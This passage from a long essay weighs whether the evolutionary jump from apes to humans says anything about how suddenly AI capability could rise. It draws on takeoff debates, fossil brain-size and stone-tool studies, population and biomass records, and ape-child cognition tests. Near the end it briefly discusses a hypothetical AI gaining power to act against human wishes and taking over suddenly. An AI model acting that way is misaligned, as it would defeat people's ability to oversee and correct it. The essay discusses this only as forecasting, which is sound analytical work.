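Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AIs might do AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also look for new data to learn from, for instance by running biology experiments in quick succession. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the existing one. The gains should also be narrower. People became capable in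 many fields by extending scientific knowledge into one after another, and an AI would similarly need data from a new field before it could excel there.

### Objections to Pope's account

Pope's calculation is too broad, because it implies that culture should outpace genes in any species that preserves more than about one part in 1.2 billion of what it learns. Chimpanzees probably preserve more than that, since they pass on ways of using tools, but their culture has hardly accumulated. For culture to accumulate, techniques also have to last long enough for someone to improve them, which can depend on a small difference in how reliably learners copy. If that difference started the human rise, Pope could be right about the backlog, and Yudkowsky could still be right that a small change in the mind released it.

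In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) doubts that the mechanism is absent from AI. He compares AIs that do AI research to people who work out how to train other people, and AIs that seek out data to people who prepare lessons for their children. So Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff would be forms of cultural learning. Mowshowitz also sees no reason why a jump should require a billionfold difference in resources. An AI that matched human researchers, but ran faster and in many copies, might speed up progress by orders of magnitude. The takeoff would then last a few years at most, compared with centuries for industrial civilisation and millennia for farming.

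Mowshowitz adds that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely have taken this as evidence for gradual progress in AI, so the opposite history must be some evidence for sudden progress. Pope replies that the backlog made a human jump almost certain whether or not minds in general tend to jump in capability, so the jump is no evidence about that tendency. He calls Mowshowitz's alternative history almost impossible. He also sees only a moderate similarity between human culture and AIs that gather their own data, and a low one between culture and AIs that do research. Pope's defence depends on his explanation of the human jump, and biologists haven't settled what started cumulative culture.

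Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he says that Pope leaves out much of what makes knowledge grow. People have to produce and pass on ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models are excellent at taking in human ideas, but in early 2025 Byrnes thought they did very little lasting selection and accumulation of ideas without human help.

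Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. AI could already do something similar where a computer could check the results. In chess, a program could determine who had won each game AlphaZero played, and proof-checking programs can confirm that a formal proof is correct. People built up mathematics without such programs because they can judge intuitively whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. Byrnes expects that an AI with the same ability in every field could go arbitrarily far beyond existing knowledge.

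In 2023, Pope had discussed this kind of learning, in which a model generates many answers, scores them and trains on the best. He argued that in most fields the scores eventually stop reflecting quality. Byrnes thinks Pope underestimates how much the scoring itself can improve. AI's later successes in mathematics don't settle the disagreement, because mathematical answers are among the easiest to check.

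Byrnes imagines that a designer, rather than natural selection, created the human brain, finished it 100,000 years ago and then left it alone. People have since gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without larger brains or better learning algorithms. Language models, in contrast, improve because people keep giving them more data, larger networks and new training methods. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the point when AI starts to learn open-endedly by itself. He distinguishes this from AIs building better AIs, which would correspond to early humans breeding more intelligent descendants.

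Byrnes doesn't think the turn has to happen overnight. He would bet that it takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. Open-ended learning can be slow, since the people in his story took almost 90,000 years to begin farming. An AI could learn much faster, but we can't infer that from the human record because it depends on computers.

### Whether AI has a blocked channel of its own

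Current AI does resemble Pope's animals in one respect. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after its release, so anything it works out during a conversation is lost unless someone saves it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference lecture, raises the possibility that AIs with this ability will soon be widely used. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that the problem may be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

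This is the best candidate for a blocked channel that is now opening. AIs could also benefit more from it than people did, because copies of one model might pool their experience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), imagines a server running billions of human-like intelligences, which can copy and merge everything they learn.

But the backlog should be much smaller than the human one. Suppose a company uses ten times as much computing power to run a model as it used to train it, and continual learning turns all of this into further training. The model then receives 11 times as much training as before. It may learn more per unit of computing power from real work than from ordinary text, but it would have to learn about ten thousand times as much per unit to approach the 100,000-fold acceleration that Pope attributes to culture.

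The channel isn't completely blocked now, either, because developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes points out that if language models did learn continually, the learning would come from ordinary code that collects data and retrains them in a loop. Developers can run a slow version of that loop between releases. Automating it might shorten each cycle from months to days, which would be a large speedup but still smaller than the one Pope describes.

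Shared memory is a weaker candidate. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can save notes and programs for other agents to read, much as people use writing. But language models learned from human writing, so unlike apes, they never lacked this channel. Byrnes also thinks a model can take in far less while working than it can learn through changes to its weights.

AI research by AIs fits Pope's mechanism least well. Leading companies already rely on AI for a growing share of their research, but human researchers were publishing and building on each other's results long before that. AI speeds up that process rather than preserving knowledge that used to be lost. This speedup could still cause very rapid progress, but our ancestors had nothing comparable, so the human jump is a poor guide to how rapid it would be.

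### The threshold argument of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the chimpanzee comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that AI progress looks smooth on some measures and that hominin brains grew gradually, but they argue that a smooth change in one quantity can have an abrupt effect. Their example is the nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky had also used in 2013. A little more uranium moves the number of new neutrons per neutron from just below one to just above it, so the reaction grows instead of dying out, although the underlying physics stays the same.

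If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to 0.99 new ones on average, practically none are left after 1,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.01, there are about 21 million.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human evolution crossed at least one such threshold. They point out that a human brain is mainly an enlarged chimpanzee brain. The threshold might have involved communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. AIs might already be past some of these thresholds, because they had access to human language and science from the start. They might also lack something that never held people back, such as long-term memory or continual learning, and improve abruptly when developers add it.

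Size alone looks unlikely to cause a sudden jump in capability. According to the supplement, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters (weights) in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The human brain is 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the models went through about six successive increases of that proportion. They became much more useful, but none of the six increases opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. There could still be a threshold at a larger size, or one that depends on size combined with something else.

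The nuclear comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument. The physicists who built the first reactor knew which number mattered and could measure how close it was to one. Nobody knows the corresponding number for intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should act early because a smooth trend can't show that a threshold is far away, but the trend can't show that one is near either.

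### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes expects the decisive step to come from outside current methods. In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. The cortex, the outer part of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all use roughly the same method to learn vision, language and planning. The brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and not much of it evolved after the split from chimpanzees. Yet the same design let people invent computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah.

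Byrnes thinks this algorithm would cause a jump because of the way it would learn. Language models became useful early by imitating human writing. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, and would seem unimpressive beside language models for most of that time. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, it would need little further development to surpass people. Byrnes guesses that going from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence would take at most two years and 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* allows for millions of person-years. He also thinks that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system to human level.

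In 2013, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to drive the intelligence explosion. Byrnes argues instead that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general ability that matters, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of a takeoff that would be fast anyway.

Evolution supports part of this case. Humans and chimpanzees split recently, which limits how much their brains can differ, but the cortex they share took far longer to evolve. A compact design can also be very hard to get working. A reader commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* remarked that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, although they took many years of research to develop. Byrnes argues in the essay that slow progress would require an obstacle that keeps a clearly promising system from reaching superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't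 think of one.

Another objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points out that wheels on suitcases came surprisingly late and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Many mathematical proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover, and he argues that the same could be true of a simple learning algorithm. Language models might find the algorithm before people do, in which case it would arrive in a world that AI had already changed a great deal. Byrnes doubts this because he expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines. That forecast looks doubtful now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

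The AI pioneer Yann LeCun shares Byrnes's doubt that language models are enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that scaling them up will not produce human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* replies that larger models still bring better results, so companies have little reason to risk switching methods. If a better method did appear, though, the large laboratories could quickly use it to train systems the size of a human brain. Earlier methods had to wait for computers to become powerful enough, so a new one might advance more suddenly.

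### What has changed since 2008

In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Collier objects that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity will get only one real chance to align a superintelligence. Collier thinks this requires a radical break in progress, because otherwise people could learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. The book's online supplement agrees, arguing that AI that keeps improving will eventually surpass people, however fast it improves. That is true, but it doesn't answer Collier's point about the single chance. If later systems closely resemble earlier ones, experience with the earlier ones should be of some use.

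Continuity might not be enough for safety, either. The philosopher Will MacAskill, another critic of the book, denies in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he thinks things will be totally fine as long as the trends in AI capability don't change. Other critics who discuss the book's use of evolution have mostly disputed what evolution implies about AIs' goals, and have said less about jumps in capability.

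Collier also complains that the core of the story is the same as in 2008, when Yudkowsky had hand-written programs in mind and saw little promise in neural networks. The chimpanzee comparison is almost unchanged, and so is the inference that a modest change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in power. But self-improvement, which used to be the main cause of the predicted jump, is now only one possible cause. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider an extremely fast takeoff fairly likely, but their main conclusion no longer depends on it.

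The supplement's case for a threshold relies on the similarity between human and chimpanzee brains, which Yudkowsky had treated in 2008 as only a light hint of one. The case also leaves out the detailed 2013 estimates of returns to intelligence. The supplement's answer to whether AI will cross a threshold is "Probably", but it offers no new evidence from biology.

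## Which measure makes human origins look discontinuous

Whether human origins look sudden depends on what one measures. The hominin brain took about three million years to triple in size, whereas the human population has multiplied about two thousandfold in the past 12,000 years, with no increase in average brain size. People who cite the human jump as evidence about AI therefore need to specify what jumped. Some of the possible measures are much better documented than others.

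### Brain size

Brains don't fossilise, but the space inside a skull is a good guide to brain size. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) sorted skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old into 200,000-year intervals and compared six statistical models of how the average size had changed. In one model, brain size stays level, jumps and stays level again, as it would with a single great leap. A steady upward trend fitted far better than this model or any of the others. It still fitted best when the researchers changed the width of the intervals, and leaving out ten badly damaged skulls made no difference.

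Average brain size across all hominins can rise because brains grow within populations, or because large-brained species appear and small-brained ones die out. George Washington University's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years* reports that growth within populations accounted for 64 or 88 percent of the increase, depending on how many species one recognises. The appearance and extinction of species mattered around two million years ago, when *Homo* appeared and some of its smaller-brained relatives died out.

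Püschel and colleagues studied 285 skulls going back about seven million years. Many have uncertain dates and most have no matching body weight, so the researchers made 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible values and combined them with 1,000 possible family trees. They found that brain size grew faster within later species. The increase was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, an early southern African species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The researchers think this fits a feedback between brains and culture or language. It also fits Yudkowsky's claim that improvements to the brain did not become much harder to find, although stronger selection for large brains could have produced the same acceleration.

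*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) reports less even growth. Gingerich merged the data from 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 specimens and identified four phases. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, increased until 1.5 million years ago, levelled off until 700,000 years ago and then increased again almost to the end of the Ice Age. The boundaries between phases are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. The two level phases fit Tattersall's account of frequent periods without growth. They don't contradict the steady trend that Du and colleagues found, because a trend over three million years can include long pauses.

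None of these studies could detect a burst of growth that lasted a few thousand years, because fossil dates are typically precise only to about 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically moved up or down by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, much as other traits do in living animals. If every step had been upward, the whole increase of about 13 standard deviations would have taken 87 generations, or a little over 2,000 years. No population could keep that up, but natural selection could clearly have enlarged the brain much faster than it did.

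Du and colleagues tested a more realistic case, in which selection of ordinary strength favoured larger brains without interruption. They calculate that brains would then have grown by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years and tripled in 1.8 million years. Growth within populations was slower than this in every interval except one, between 1.7 and 1.4 million years ago. The researchers infer that selection came in episodes, separated by pauses too short to see in the fossils. So the evidence rules out a single leap from an ape-sized brain to a human one, but is consistent with many short bursts.

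It isn't certain that the growth had a consistent direction. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* examined the shape of the braincase within *Homo* only. The best-fitting model was a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go down as up, although the expansion looks roughly like a straight line. If brains grew this way, their growth is weak evidence about the returns to thinking. Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, studied hominins as a whole and found that a model with both a direction and an accelerating pace fitted best, though only slightly better than one with acceleration alone.

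If the growth of hominin brains was directional, its duration is more remarkable than its speed. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an analysis of 251 series of fossil measurements from 53 lineages. Change in a consistent direction best explained only 5 percent of the series, or 13 percent with more sensitive methods. Such episodes are usually rare or too brief to see, but hominin brains kept growing, with pauses, for about two million years.

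### Stone tools

Ability does not necessarily increase in proportion to brain size, so archaeologists look for signs of it in what hominins made. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools. The sample included 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*.

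The researchers also needed a baseline for how complex a tool could become without cumulative culture. They used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones that inexperienced people had chipped in experiments, and stones that experimenters had flaked at random. These took one to six steps to make. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), hominin tools stayed within that range until 1.8 million years ago. They took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards, when they first became significantly more complex than the baseline.

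This is the clearest change of pace in the record before farming. It came soon after Gingerich's last phase of brain growth began, as one would expect if culture and brain growth reinforced each other. But it was not a leap, because the simplest tools after 600,000 years ago took fewer steps than the most complex ones before then, and the longest sequence may have come very late. Scientific American reports that a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19 steps. The upper end of a range also tends to rise when archaeologists have more sites to sample, as they usually do for recent periods.

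A different measure of the same tools gives a different date for the jump. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that the length of cutting edge people got from a given weight of stone rose sharply from the earliest tools to those of the Middle Palaeolithic, which began roughly 300,000 years ago, and then levelled off. Blades kept getting smaller throughout the measured period. The greatest distance over which people moved stone grew about a hundredfold, from local sources to several hundred kilometres by the coldest part of the last Ice Age. Depending on the measure, someone looking for a jump in "technology" could find it at several points or not at all.

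First dates also tend to be too late, because early sites are so rare. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key 2026) estimates statistically that hominins began to flake stone about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest known tools. It describes the changes from one kind of toolmaking to the next as gradual and overlapping. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues 2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make tools. If they never forgot, they passed on a simple technique for over a million years with little improvement. Henrich's model would predict this for a population that could sustain easy skills but not hard ones.

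### The supposed revolution of 50,000 years ago

The best-known claim of a sudden mental change is the "human revolution" model, which places the change much later. Under this model, modern behaviour appeared almost simultaneously across Africa, Europe and Asia between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago, perhaps because the brain was reorganised or language began. Such a change would fit the argument for sudden jumps in AI capability well, because human brains had already reached their modern size, so a small change in design would have had a large effect within a few thousand years.

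In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) replied that most of the supposed novelties, including blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance exchange, had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different places and times. They thought other archaeologists had concentrated too much on Europe. Modern humans reached Europe late and brought these skills with them, so a gradual development in Africa looks sudden in the European record.

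Not everyone accepted the earlier evidence. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes the opposing view, that only sites less than 40,000 years old routinely show the ingenuity of hunter-gatherers known from history. On this view, a claim of older art should rest on many clearly patterned objects from undisturbed layers, which is a strict standard for behaviour that may leave few traces. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, cite research on living African foragers, who can leave very little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour. But they also cite a test that found an increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago that better preservation could not explain.

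Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, returned to the question with two more decades of African finds. They found neither a point at which a complete set of modern behaviours appeared nor a steady build-up across the whole continent. Innovations came and went at different times in different regions, with no direct connection to a change in the brain. The archaeologist John Shea sees a similar pattern in East African stone tools from 284,000 to 6,000 years ago. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't*, he thinks the tools varied constantly with people's needs and did not steadily accumulate.

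If this is right, people much like us lived for more than 200,000 years without lasting technological growth. That favours Hanson's emphasis on shared knowledge, since people could evidently invent things but their inventions often didn't last. It doesn't rule out an earlier mental change. Colagè and d'Errico examined how 103 prehistoric skills and customs could have passed from one generation to the next. They concluded that hominins could explain things to each other, perhaps with gestures and words, at least 600,000 years ago, and that a tipping point towards modern language came between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

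### Population

Population is the measure closest to what natural selection was optimizing, but nobody can count prehistoric people directly. Hanson's series has only two estimates from before 10,000 BC. A common estimate of the population when farming began, 12,000 years ago, is four million, but published figures range from one to ten million.

Genetic estimates don't settle the matter. Geneticists calculate an effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would have the same genetic diversity as the real one. For humans it is about 10,000, even though eight billion people are now alive, because genetic diversity takes a very long time to increase after a population grows rapidly. These estimates also cover only groups that left living descendants, so they would miss a large population that died out.

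Hu and colleagues (2023) inferred from modern genomes that the ancestral population of everyone alive today fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Other geneticists dispute the method. If the result is correct, the population collapsed during a period when growth appears smooth in Hanson's data, shortly before brains and tools began to change faster.

Farming is a much clearer break. About 200 million people were alive 2,000 years ago, a billion by the early nineteenth century and eight billion by 2022. An increase this large would be clear even if the prehistoric figures were badly wrong. But the break came at least 200,000 years after *Homo sapiens* appeared, so a change in the brain can't have been its immediate cause.

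### Effects on other species

Biomass, the total weight of living things, compares humans with other animals more directly. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and their livestock about 630 million. All wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million tonnes, and marine mammals about 40 million. People and livestock outweigh wild land mammals by about 50 to one.

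Most of this dominance is very recent. At today's average human weight, four million foragers would have weighed about 0.2 million tonnes. That is one percent of the weight of today's wild land mammals, which were far more numerous in the foragers' time. A later study by Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimated that wild mammals still weighed about as much as people and livestock combined in the 1850s. By biomass, then, humans with modern brains were an unimportant species for nearly all of their history.

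Extinctions suggest that humans had large effects on the world before farming. Barnosky and colleagues (2004) counted about 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of animals heavier than 44 kilograms that were alive 50,000 years ago. At least 97 of them had disappeared by 10,000 years ago. The losses were heavy in Australia and the Americas, where people were newcomers, and lighter in Africa, where animals had lived alongside hominins for millions of years. The climate was also changing, and researchers disagree about how much of the loss it caused. But if hunting and burning caused a large part of it, a few million people with stone tools had transformed whole continents before anyone farmed.

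The dates of the extinctions depend on when people arrived as well as on what they could do. A species that spreads gradually across the world may have a sudden effect on every continent it reaches. As with the European caves, the record from one place can show a sudden change even when the species as a whole changed gradually.

### The measures side by side

Doubling times make these records easier to compare. If a quantity grows by a factor *R* over *t* years, it doubles every *t* × ln 2 / ln *R* years. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain volume of 450 ml for *Australopithecus* and at least 1,350 ml for *Homo sapiens*. Threefold growth between 3.2 million and 300,000 years ago is one doubling every 1.8 million years. Gingerich's long-term trend implies one every 1.7 to 1.8 million years. The tool figures below are for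 the most complex sequences in each period. The population figures for 2 million and 750,000 years ago are Hanson's.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 3.2 million to 300,000 years ago | 450 to 1,350 ml | 1.8 million years |
| Steps in stone tools | 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | 1.5 million years |
| Steps in stone tools | 600,000 to 10,000 years ago | 7 to 18 | 430,000 years |
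| Population | 2 million to 750,000 years ago | 10,000 to 500,000 | 220,000 years |
| Population | 750,000 to 12,000 years ago | 500,000 to 4 million | 250,000 years |
| Population | 12,000 to 2,000 years ago | 4 million to 200 million | 1,800 years |
| Population | 2,000 to 200 years ago | 200 million to 1 billion | 780 years |
| Population | The past 200 years or so | 1 billion to 8 billion | About 75 years |

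We can also apply AI Impacts' measure, years of earlier progress, to these series. The fastest brain growth probably came with early *Homo*. Even if the whole 85 percent increase from Lucy's species to early African *Homo erectus* happened between 2 and 1.5 million years ago, the growth in that half-million years would equal about 1.6 million years of progress at the average rate. For stone tools, the growth since 600,000 years ago equals two million years of progress at the previous rate. Both series sped up about threefold.

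The first 10,000 years of farming brought as much population growth as 1.4 million years at the foragers' rate, a speed-up of about 140 times. That estimate rises to 5.6 million years if only one million people were alive when farming began, and falls to about 740,000 if there were ten million. Industry then brought about 2,300 years of growth at the farmers' rate in little more than 200 years, a speed-up of about ten times. The transition to industry looks more dramatic in Hanson's growth modes than in population figures because people also became much richer.

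These results depend heavily on the assumption that the earlier trend was exponential. If the foraging population had grown by a constant number of people each year, adding another 196 million would have taken 41 million years. For brain size, an observer two million years ago would have seen more than a million years of almost no growth and extrapolated a flat line. Measured against that line, any later growth equals an unlimited number of years of progress.

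Even the rise of farming isn't a discontinuity under AI Impacts' strict definition, which requires a particular advance to push the measure well above its trend. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, and farming was not a single invention. The population figures show a large change in the growth rate, and the tools show a smaller one. No series long enough to have a trend shows a sudden jump at the origin of humans.

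### How gradual change can have abrupt effects

Hominins' abilities could have changed abruptly even though the record of their brains is smooth. Suppose making a tool takes several steps, all of which must succeed, and a toolmaker has the same probability of performing each one correctly. The chance of finishing the tool is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing a 3-step tool | Chance of finishing an 18-step tool |
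|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 2% |
| 90% | 73% | 15% |
| 95% | 86% | 40% |
| 99% | 97% | 83% |

As toolmakers gradually become more reliable, simple tools get somewhat easier to make, while complex ones go from almost impossible to routine. An archaeologist who looked only for 18-step tools would find none for a very long time and then a great many, even though the toolmakers never changed abruptly. Real toolmakers can correct some of their mistakes, which weakens the effect.

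Competition can have a similar effect. Suppose one group grows 1 percent faster per generation than its neighbours. Its share of the total population will rise from 1 percent to 99 percent in about 920 generations, or 23,000 years. In fossils dated to the nearest 100,000 years, the replacement would look instantaneous, although the advantage was small and constant.

These examples support Yudkowsky's general point that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth results. They also weaken the inference from a sharp result to a sharp cause. Humans replaced all other hominins, and only humans build rockets, but neither fact shows whether the change in the underlying ability was large.

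### Which measure each argument needs

Yudkowsky uses two measures for different purposes. His 2013 argument about returns to intelligence depends on hominin brains having grown at a steady or increasing pace, which the fossils mostly support. His argument from the gap between humans and chimpanzees depends on a measure of power over the world, and the timing fits that argument poorly. In his own example, reaching the Moon, humans scored zero along with chimpanzees until the twentieth century, after some 300,000 years with much the same brain. A better brain may have been necessary for space travel, but something else determined when it happened.

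Yudkowsky could reply that 300,000 years is short compared with the history of life, so the evolution of the human brain and the invention of the rocket count as a single event. That is reasonable on an evolutionary timescale, but it means most of the jump in power came after the change in design, as population and knowledge grew. An AI might go through this later stage much faster than humans did, though we can't estimate how much faster from human origins.

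Christiano's account requires steady progress on what natural selection was optimizing and sudden progress only on other things. The closest available measure of what it was optimizing is the forager population, which seems to have doubled about every 250,000 years both before and after tools became complex, as Christiano would predict. But there are so few estimates that a jump followed by a collapse would produce the same figures.

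Hanson's account fits the population data best, because the great accelerations in population growth came with farming and industry, without larger brains. The tool record also fits his account, though less well. If cumulative culture began by 600,000 years ago, it took more than half a million years to make much difference to the number of people.

That delay is a problem for Pope, who calculates that culture should advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. For most of the last 600,000 years, the most complex tools improved only about four times as fast as brains had grown. Even today, the population doubles about 24,000 times as fast as brain volume did. The number of steps in making a stone tool is a crude measure of knowledge, and Pope could reply that people at first preserved very little of what they learned. But then the release of stored-up learning he describes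 was gradual and very long, and he needs something besides the opening of the channel to explain why progress has been so fast in the last 12,000 years.

Tests that compare living apes with children could measure individual ability more directly than any of these records, but they can't show how the difference arose over time.

### The corresponding measures for AI

Each record has a rough counterpart in AI, and a jump in one of them need not appear in the others.

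| Measure of human origins | Nearest measure of AI | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | Computing power or number of parameters | Better designs of the same size |
| Complexity of tools | Test scores, or the length of task a system can finish | Abilities that nobody tests |
| Population | Number of copies running, or economic output | Abilities that nobody has put to use |
| Biomass and extinctions | Control over events | Influence that nobody notices |

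Growth in computing power, like growth in brain volume, is easy to record and hard to interpret. Developers add computing power when they have the money, so a smooth curve is weak evidence about whether the next increase will bring a new ability. People who expect gradual progress therefore can't rely on either measure alone.

Test scores are closer to what people want to know, but whether they jump can depend on the scoring rule. The calculation for the 18-step tool also applies to a program that has to complete 18 steps without a mistake. Scores will rise sharply on a test that gives credit only for the finished job, even though scores on single steps rise smoothly. Unlike archaeologists, AI researchers can measure the single steps in advance and work out when long tasks will become possible.

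The number of AI systems could grow far faster than any animal population because software is easy to copy. The first farmers' descendants took thousands of years to become numerous, a delay that a successful AI system would not face. AI Impacts concluded that copying the first AGI would normally amplify an existing jump rather than cause one, because the AGI would replace many copies of a slightly worse program.

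Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses economic output, which corresponds most closely to Hanson's series. Output measures how much the world has changed well, but it can lag far behind ability. An observer who judged early *Homo sapiens* by population would have seen nothing unusual for almost all of the species' existence. If companies or regulators delay the use of a capable AI, output could likewise stay on its old trend after the AI is built.

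Control over events is the measure that matters most to people who fear a sudden takeover, but it is the hardest to graph. It has no agreed unit, and a machine's power to act against human wishes might stay at zero until the first serious case. AI Impacts, which does not count changes from zero as discontinuities, argues that an important new ability in a technology would come with a jump in some broader measure with a longer history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. But what happened to the large animals of Australia and the Americas is a reason for caution about relying on such measures. People had developed their skills elsewhere for hundreds of thousands of years before reaching those continents, so no trend within either one could have shown that they were coming.

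## Whether human intelligence is one general mechanism or many tools

The claim that a small change in a mind can bring a large gain in power is easier to believe if human intelligence is one general mechanism. A developer who found that mechanism could make an AI better at law, chemistry and persuasion all at once. If people instead rely on many separate tools, developers will have to build or train each one, and progress should come piece by piece. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how much of the human mind is domain-general, meaning that it works across many kinds of problem, and how much is domain-specific, meaning that it is specialised for one. AI researchers now apply some of the statistical methods from that debate to language models.

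### A core, a toolbox or a set of services

Yudkowsky thinks humans have a core of general ability, since brains that evolved for making hand axes could also design nuclear reactors. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, he infers that a mind can "eat whole swaths of domains at once". No species 95 percent as general as humans ever had a tenth of their impact, and Yudkowsky attributes this to how such minds work, regardless of what evolution selected for.

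Yudkowsky distinguishes this deep generality from a shallow kind that AI already had in 2021. GPT-3 could handle many text tasks and DeepMind's MuZero could play many video games, both better than a chimpanzee could, but he still considered them less intelligent than a chimpanzee. In his view, training stores superficial patterns much faster than evolution can add genes, so an AI can cover many subjects without the core, and finding the core later could still cause a jump. This makes his view hard to test on language models, because he can call any breadth they achieve shallow.

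Hanson doubts that there is such a core. In his 2014 blog post *I Still Don't Get Foom*, he treats intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Such an average is hard to raise quickly. Doubling a system's ability at one of a hundred equally important tasks raises the average by only 1 percent. During the 2008 debate he praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of everyday facts, because he expected AI to need a great deal of content more than it needed a clever design. Language models do need enormous amounts of content, but they absorb it from ordinary text with one general method, without anyone typing in the facts one by one.

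The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to superhuman AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of narrow services, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking another system's work. Together they could do everything people imagine a superintelligent machine doing, including developing new services, without any one system having all the abilities. Drexler separates the ability to learn from competence. A child learns quickly but can't do much yet, whereas an expert can be competent without learning anything new. A company could likewise use a powerful learning system to produce many narrow products.

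In Drexler's picture, progress could be rapid because automated research would speed up work on every service. But the gains would be spread over many tools that people could inspect and replace individually. Today's AI only partly resembles this. Companies sell a single model for programming, translation and medical questions, which looks more like one general system than a set of services. But they also connect it to search engines, calculators and other programs. And they normally stop training a model before they release it, so learning and competence are separate in roughly the way Drexler described.

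### What young children and apes can do

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known test of whether humans are cleverer than apes at everything. The researchers reasoned that if humans have more general intelligence, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from other people, young children should handle objects about as well as apes but already be well ahead in dealing with people.

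The researchers gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres, in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, most of which involved finding or obtaining a reward. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

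| Skill | What the tasks required | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Keeping track of rewards after they had moved | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | Picking the larger amount | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | Using sounds, shapes or tools to get a reward | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | Copying a solution after watching someone | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Understanding and giving signals such as pointing | 72 | 57 | 55 |
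| Theory of mind | Following a gaze, recognising what someone meant to do | 65 | 40 | 36 |

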